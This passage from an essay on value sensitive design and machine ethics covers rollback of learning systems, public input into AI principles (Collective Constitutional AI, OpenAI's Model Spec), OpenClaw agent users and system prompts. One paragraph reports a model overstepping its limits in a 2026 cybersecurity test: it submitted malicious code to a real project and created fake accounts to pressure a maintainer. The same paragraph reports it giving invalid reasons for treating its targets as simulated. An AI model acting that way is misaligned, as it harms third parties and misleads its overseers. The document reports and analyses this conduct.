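These measures would have worked together in the case of the customer service agent that learned from a high rating to grant unjustified refunds. If the company had saved the agent's memory and tested the agent every ten rounds, the agent would have failed the test at round 60, and the company could have restored the memory from round 50. A log would have let engineers trace the failure to the highly rated refund and stop the agent from treating ratings as proof that it had acted well. Restoring the memory alone would probably have led to the same failure again, and neither step would have recovered the money already refunded.

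Van de Poel wants designers to build in meta-values as hard constraints, so that a system cannot disembody them as it might disembody fairness or privacy. He leaves fairness and avoiding harm off the list because their meaning depends more on context and may change. This keeps the list short, but the control it provides depends on the values he leaves out. Stored versions let the company go back to an earlier system, but it still needs a standard of fair refunds to know that it should go back. If people's values have changed in the meantime, every stored version may be unacceptable.

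Restoring the agent to its state at round 50 would also erase anything useful it had learned since then, such as how to help customers with a new product. The approach works best where harm is small, frequent and easy to notice. An autonomous weapon that had learned to mistake farm tools for rifles might kill someone before anyone knew to restore it.

Van de Poel accepts that his approach will not prevent every harm. He treats the introduction of AI into society as an experiment and asks under what conditions it is acceptable. He also wants designers to leave systems somewhat open to human intervention, although engineers often try to make products foolproof. He would keep safeguards such as a chainsaw that protects users' hands by starting only when they press two switches. But closing off every unplanned use of an adaptive system could remove the means of correcting it, and would prevent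 users from giving it priorities that its designers did not share.

### Extending VSD over the life of a system

Someone has to carry out this monitoring and correction, but VSD as Friedman and colleagues defined it covers only the design process. In *Mapping Value Sensitive Design onto AI for Social Good Principles* (2021), Umbrello and van de Poel proposed extending it to the whole life of an AI system. Designers would keep monitoring how the system affects values after its release and redesign it when it has unintended effects.

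The robot vacuum team might return to some of the homes after six months to check that a software update had not switched off the deletion of pictures, and to ask guests whether anything new bothered them. If guests had begun to object to the stored floor plan, the team would add a norm about maps to its values hierarchy and send out a revised program. The three investigations would stay the same, but the empirical one would study people who live with the robot, not only people who imagine living with it.

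This also changes who has to pay for VSD. A company can finish a design project and move its staff elsewhere, but monitoring costs money for as long as customers keep the product. Owners may not want the manufacturer to watch how their robot behaves at home, so the team would need their consent or a way to check on the robot without collecting more pictures. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, nobody can restore an earlier version unless someone else holds a copy.

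### Judging well and acting well

Van de Poel based his claim that machines were far from moral intelligence on publications from 2019 and 2020. At that time, Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories and with very limited ethics. Language models have since changed what machines can do. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, a column in *The New York Times*.

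Ratings by readers partly measure how persuasive the advice is. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports faults that such ratings could miss. Most of the models tested leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a dilemma could reverse the advice. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Newer models have overtaken the ones in these studies. Even so, "far removed" no longer describes how well machines can judge a moral problem in writing, though their judgements were still unreliable in 2025.

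A machine that can reason about morality will not necessarily act well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated reruns in which the model frequently attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 original runs, which took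 place with the model's cyber safeguards disabled.

The small models that Han and colleagues tested for household robots had a similar gap, since they could often identify the action that served a value and still choose another. Under Formosa and Ryan's definition, an artificial moral agent must act on its ethical judgements, which a model with this gap does not reliably do. Van de Poel's conclusion therefore still holds, although one of his premises now looks weak. A developer who tested a model only with moral questions could approve one that behaves badly in use. Transparency is also harder than he suggests if a system's stated reasons can be invalid, so investigators need records of what it did as well as what it wrote.

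### Combining the approaches

Poulsen thinks a machine can be safe by design and also make ethical decisions, as long as safety always takes priority. His example is an autonomous wheelchair with sensors that stop it before it hits anything. An impatient user may take over the steering and go faster, but if a collision is near, the wheelchair locks the controls and drives itself again. The example shows that a safety layer and a decision-making layer can coexist, but it is a poor example of moral reasoning because designers could give the user the same freedom with an ordinary switch.

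A robot that reminds patients to take their medicine is a better test, because a patient may refuse a dose for many reasons. Designers, patients and nurses could use VSD to agree on what the robot must never do, such as force or deceive anyone, and when it must call a nurse. Within those limits, the robot might decide whether to remind the patient again now, wait an hour or ask what is wrong. Under a proposal by Winfield and colleagues, a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and civil society representatives would ideally scrutinise its ethical rules or training cases before use. During a probationary period, perhaps the same panel would review every ethical decision the robot made. Van de Poel's stored versions would let the hospital undo what the robot had learned if it began nagging patients.

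So VSD and machine ethics can be combined. Van de Poel's argument is consistent with a machine reasoning within limits that people set and can change, but not with a machine controlling its own limits. The two approaches also conflict when stakeholders decide that a machine should not make a certain choice at all. If patients on a ward want a nurse rather than a robot to respond when they refuse treatment, improving the robot's moral reasoning does not address their objection.

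## Language-model agents: public input and values in use

Patients on a ward might decide that a robot must call a nurse whenever someone refuses treatment. An engineer can add that rule to an ordinary program in a few lines and test it. It is harder to make an agent built on a language model follow the rule, because most of the agent's behaviour comes from training on enormous amounts of text rather than from written rules. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Use for Mental Health*, contrast traditional software, which can encode values deterministically, with language models, which represent them probabilistically. For example, a model trained to be polite will be polite most of the time, but engineers cannot trace its politeness to a particular line of code.

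Developers can still influence a model with ordinary sentences, either by writing principles and training the model to follow them or by placing instructions ahead of every conversation. Nurses and patients could help write such sentences, though they could hardly help write the cost function of a navigation program. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried asking the public for input.

### Principles from a thousand Americans

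Anthropic calls its method of training on written principles Constitutional AI, and the list of principles a constitution. The model writes two responses to a prompt, picks the one that better fits a principle, and learns from many such choices. Anthropic's own constitution drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to see what would change if the public supplied the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe what they did:

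1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers turned away people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.
2. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants submitted 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.
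3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
4. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, and gave each statement a score for agreement across the groups.
5. The researchers merged similar high-scoring statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

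The score, called group-aware consensus, is

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | *A*, *s*) × P(agree | *B*, *s*),

the estimated chance that a random member of group *A* agrees with statement *s*, multiplied by the same chance for group *B*. Suppose 95% of *A* agree with a statement but only 50% of *B* do. If *A* is twice as large as *B*, 80% of all participants agree, yet the score is only 0.475. The statement would miss the cut-off, which was 0.723.

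Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers set that cut-off by accepting the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, rather than by deciding how much agreement a principle needs. They wanted to change as little as possible between the two constitutions, which makes sense in an experiment but is a poor basis for deciding what the public wants.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". This is right for a scattered minority but too simple for one that votes as a bloc, because multiplying the two chances gives the smaller group as much influence as the larger one. As an example of a scattered minority, one participant in ten might use a screen reader, with these people spread evenly over both groups. If they all reject a statement that everyone else accepts, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and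 enters the constitution. A value dam with a 10% threshold would have blocked it if their objections were strong.

Step 3 also involved more judgement than its description suggests. The researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because their model could not report anything. That was sensible for a chatbot in 2023, but an agent with an email account can report its user. Anyone who repeated the exercise for agents would have to keep the statement and face the same dilemma that arises with the smart speaker.

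### What the public's principles changed

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seed. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

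The public model showed less bias than the standard model in all nine social categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard model) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). They also differed in how they handled awkward questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

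On questions from opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two or three percentage points less similar to those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give opinions. The participants had asked for impartiality, so a model could follow their wishes and still resemble them less.

Human raters found little difference in helpfulness. On harm, the models differed by 22 points on the Elo scale, which converts wins in paired comparisons into ratings. With that gap, raters would choose one model over the other about 53% of the time. The paper labels this score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in a table, so it is unclear which model was less harmful.

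The lower bias is encouraging, but with one model per constitution, some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. The tests also didn't measure whether the model obeyed any particular principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate this. Participants voted on each principle separately, so they didn't say which should take priority when two conflicted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this left the trade-offs to the model.

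### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the United States.

Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people may reasonably disagree about the best answer, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained the ranking. Participants did not comment on the Spec itself. OpenAI then had the model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements most often involved political content, sexual or graphic material, or criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

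The 80% figure is weaker evidence for the Spec than it looks. As OpenAI points out, the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, and many sentences in the Spec allow several interpretations. Some of the agreement may come from the model's training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments. In one, a model proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. This would be impossible with a million participants, but the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

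Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that the participants had not considered, such as mass political persuasion. They adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news item, mentions new guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

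The consultation updated a single set of defaults, although OpenAI accepts that on some questions no default will satisfy everyone. The study by Li and colleagues suggests how much people's needs can differ. In about 38,000 social media posts about chatbots and mental health, people with ADHD or autism tended to be positive about their experiences, while posts about schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were more negative. A developer could not learn how to serve either group by averaging the two.

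Both companies made the final decisions. Anthropic's participants had more influence over the text because their votes selected the statements, but researchers chose the sample, the examples, the cut-off and the final wording. OpenAI's participants supplied evidence, and the company decided how to use it. OpenAI was also less willing to accept changes to instructions that rank higher in the Spec, so the public had the least influence over the rules that apply to everybody.

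A company veto is defensible because people who compare four answers to one prompt cannot see how a permissive rule might help someone running thousands of fake accounts, and the company is responsible if that happens. But participants cannot appeal if their proposals fail, and outsiders cannot easily tell a safety reason from a commercial one when the same reviewers consider both.

### From detailed rules towards judgement

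OpenAI has revised the Spec several times. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) stressed customisation, transparency and the freedom to explore ideas. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described a mixture of background values and "explicit, legible rules". The version of 29 October 2026 puts five values first. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them:

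- **Faithfulness to human intent:** understanding what people are trying to achieve and helping them do it.
- **Harm minimization:** respecting firm safety limits and considering foreseeable consequences.
- **Honesty and transparency:** being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of.
- **Human agency:** strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
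- **Care:** attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company also dropped most of its style rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

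In terms of the values hierarchy, this moves some of the specification from design time to run time. The company states the value, and the model works out what that value requires in each case. This helps in situations that nobody foresaw, where the Jiminy advisor would have no norm to apply. But the result is harder to contest in advance than a written rule, because a customer can object to the model's interpretation of "care" only after seeing what the model did.

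The change may be smaller than the new headings suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". He also complained that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that a model would learn little from them about difficult cases. This weakness matters more as judgement replaces rules, because worked examples are then among the few things that show readers how the company interprets its values.

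For now, some of these values are intended but not yet realised. OpenAI says its current models do not fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. OpenAI still decides what the Spec contains. Developers who build on its models may direct them within OpenAI's limits, and users may do so within the developers' limits. People who are neither developers nor users give the model no instructions and have to rely on its care for those affected.

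### What OpenClaw users wrote about

Consultations reveal what people want from a model before it acts for them. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied what people wrote once an agent was doing their work. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025 that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can read files, run commands and spend money between receiving an instruction and reporting back. Ma and colleagues call this period a run.

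The researchers collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between 31 January and 26 April 2026. A language model screened them for first-hand accounts. GPT-5 mini then searched each remaining post for one excerpt that revealed a value. It labelled the value, the part of the agent concerned, whether the user got what they valued, and any consequence for the user. This produced 73,093 posts coded with 21 values and 18 parts or aspects of the agent, such as its memory, underlying model and running cost.

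Twelve of the values came from the founders' list of thirteen. Ma and colleagues left out courtesy and added nine others, including dependability, affordability and security. The nine additions account for 60% of the posts, so most posts would have lacked a good label under the original list alone. Autonomy and dependability were the most common values, at about 20% each.

Ma and colleagues arranged the 21 values in six groups. The last column below shows the rate they would expect for each group, given the parts of the agent its posts discussed, since users are unhappier with some parts than others.

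| Value group | What it covers | Value fulfilled | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | The user's own goals, welfare and calm | 77.3% | 60.3% |
| Reviewability | Seeing, approving and answering for what the agent does | 53.9% | 60.4% |
| Affordable operation | The money and resources a run consumes | 47.9% | 44.4% |
| Dependable operation | Whether the service works and can be repaired | 46.9% | 56.7% |
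| Bounded reach | What the agent may access, and who controls that | 44.4% | 55.2% |
| Equitable access | Who can use the agent at all | 42.8% | 51.6% |

The way the labels were defined probably explains part of why OpenClaw appears good for autonomy and bad for equality. The instructions to GPT-5 mini defined autonomy as a person's ability to pursue their own goals, and assigned repeated incorrect results to dependability. If an agent paid for a user's parking on time, the case would tend to count as a success for autonomy, but if the agent kept failing to pay, it would tend to count as a failure of dependability.

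The instructions also counted a value as unfulfilled if the user merely asked for it. In their example, a beginner who does not know where to start counts against usability before the agent has done anything. People often go to Reddit for help with installing software, so the low figure for equitable access partly reflects why they post there. Many people still got stuck, and some of those who gave up probably never posted.

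### Value-sensitive delegation

The study's main claim is that values cluster more around the conditions users set for a run than around its results. Of the posts about affordability, 54.4% were about what a run consumed, compared with 13.0% of all posts. Of the posts about bounded reach, 46.5% were about what the agent could reach, compared with 8.2% overall. Posts about equitable access were typically about installing the agent and logging in, while those about reviewability focused on records of what the agent had done and points where it asked for approval.

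These associations are less surprising than they look, because a post about a value defined by cost will usually concern costs. The users' accounts of what they could and couldn't control are more informative. One user found the agent using an expensive model 48 times a day just to check whether anything was scheduled. Another set an alert for messages over 40,000 tokens, the chunks of text that companies charge for, and still saw messages pass 100,000.

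Ma and colleagues use such accounts to define value-sensitive delegation, which links a value to an operating condition (a limit or setting the user chooses for a run) and to the time when the user can still change it. They identify five conditions: the choice of model and computer, the payment arrangement, the access granted, the approvals and records, and the initial installation. Before a run begins, for instance, a user can limit which files the agent may read, but the user may not learn what the run cost until the bill arrives.

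Ma and colleagues distinguish three forms of oversight that designers often lump together, which differ in when they involve the user. A gate is a limit that users set once, such as a rule that no email goes out without a person's approval. A record lets users check afterwards what the agent did. A request interrupts the run and needs an answer. Users were content with gates and records but disliked requests about things they had already approved and requests that appeared on a screen nobody was watching.

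Ma and colleagues' most useful recommendation for designers is to replace spending alerts with a limit that the agent cannot exceed. The limit is a rule in the sense used earlier for the self-driving car, whereas an alert only reports what has already happened. However, an agent that runs out of money halfway through a job may leave files in a mess. Ma and colleagues also want agents to start with narrow access that users can widen, approvals to last, and users to write a test of completion in advance. They concede that nothing in their data shows narrower access would have prevented an incident.

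In all six groups, most posts that mentioned the work of watching the agent described an unfulfilled value. Ma and colleagues infer that supervision is a burden inherent in delegation. The data do not establish this, because the label covers checking, "babysitting" and mental effort, and people seldom post about supervision that went smoothly.

### How far to trust the coding

Six people in three pairs checked GPT-5 mini's labels on 400 posts. They saw the model's labels before deciding, and a blank counted as agreement. The model's value labels matched their decisions 94.3% of the time. People tend to accept a plausible answer when they see one, so coders who hadn't seen the model's labels would probably have agreed with it less often.

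Agreement was also below average for rare values. When Ma and colleagues gave every value equal weight, however few posts it had, the score for agreement (the macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1) fell to 0.635. For six values, including accountability, informed consent and freedom from bias, the 400 posts contained no example that the coders agreed on. Ma and colleagues had used the same posts to develop the coding scheme, so the results don't measure how well it works on new ones. The first screening step was checked separately on only 50 posts, and it missed about a fifth of the genuine first-hand accounts.

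Relying on Reddit posts limits the findings further. The posts come from early adopters in the agent's first months, and one user may have written dozens of them, so 77.3% is a share of posts, not of people. Nobody checked whether the agent had done what users said it did.

People affected by an agent they didn't choose to use are almost absent from these 73,093 posts. One user had OpenClaw write to websites to offer guest articles, and described the results with satisfaction. The editors who received those messages are indirect stakeholders, but they may not have known that an agent wrote to them, and a search for posts about using OpenClaw would rarely find them. The same is true of a colleague whose emails the agent reads. A team that relied only on these posts for its empirical investigation would learn a lot about bills but very little about how other people experience privacy. It would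 also need to interview some of those editors and colleagues.

### Instructions that users cannot see

OpenClaw users set many of the agent's conditions themselves, whereas people who use a company's chatbot often work under conditions they have never read. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before a conversation, and it takes priority over the user's requests. If it forbids copyrighted pictures, the model should refuse to draw a famous game character, however politely the user asks.

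A company can change these instructions much faster than it can retrain a model. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces edits to the prompt for xAI's Grok in July 2025, around the time it produced hate speech. On 9 July the company deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 12 July it added a similar instruction, and on 15 July it told the model to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. Each edit changed the values the system served, and xAI did not have to consult users about any of them.

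Neumann and colleagues analysed published and leaked system prompts, then surveyed 109 people about them. Participants especially wanted prompts to protect privacy and avoid bias. They overwhelmingly wanted to know what the prompts contained. They also wanted some control over them, though how much depended on what the instruction was about.

Companies have some good reasons to keep prompts secret. A published safety instruction is easier to get around, and competitors can copy a well-written prompt. It is also easy to say in a survey that you want transparency, but most users would probably ignore long prompts that change every few days, as they ignore constant requests to accept cookies. Publication would still help journalists, regulators and the few users who do read the prompts. Without it, a user who finds a model evasive cannot tell whether the cause is its training or last week's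 instructions.

### One agent for each stakeholder

A system prompt can also instruct a model to represent a particular stakeholder. In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) propose giving each stakeholder a separate language-model agent and combining the agents' recommendations by vote. In their example of a travel service, one agent represents the traveller, one represents hotels and restaurants, and one represents third parties such as residents who suffer from overtourism. Designers find out what each group wants through research, surveys, interviews or joint design sessions, and turn the findings into measurable goals.

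Like the Jiminy advisor, this design represents each party inside the machine, but it uses votes instead of formal arguments. Forster and colleagues prefer voting to discussion between the agents because earlier research found that discussion can favour whichever agent speaks first or argues most fluently. Voting rules have known mathematical properties, and an auditor can recalculate the result.

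The rule still has to come from somewhere. Suppose the agents rank four Italian cities as follows (the rankings are invented):

| Agent | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Venice | Trieste | Udine | Padua |
| Hotels | Venice | Trieste | Padua | Udine |
| Residents | Trieste | Udine | Padua | Venice |

Under the Borda rule, a city gets three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. Trieste wins with 7 points to Venice's 6. Under Copeland's rule, which compares the cities in pairs, Venice wins because two of the three agents prefer it to each of the others. The agents' preferences are the same in both cases, but the residents get relief from tourists under only one of the rules.

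The number of agents can also change the outcome. Forster and colleagues allow designers to split a stakeholder into several agents. If residents and an environmental group each had an agent with the residents' ranking, Trieste would win under both rules. So the designers' choice of who gets an agent, a question of standing, could decide the outcome before anyone voted. To save computing time, the framework also lets the system skip an agent whose goals it has met in recent searches, which could leave residents without a vote on the day of a festival that fills their city.

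Forster and colleagues have not yet built or tested the system. They mention an earlier comparison in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while voting tended to raise total benefit, so replacing discussion with a vote may leave those groups worse off. An agent can also represent residents only as well as its instructions describe them. If a developer writes a residents' agent from a short description of a typical local, its vote will reflect the developer's idea of what residents want, and the travel company would have to show the recommendations to real residents to find out whether they agree.
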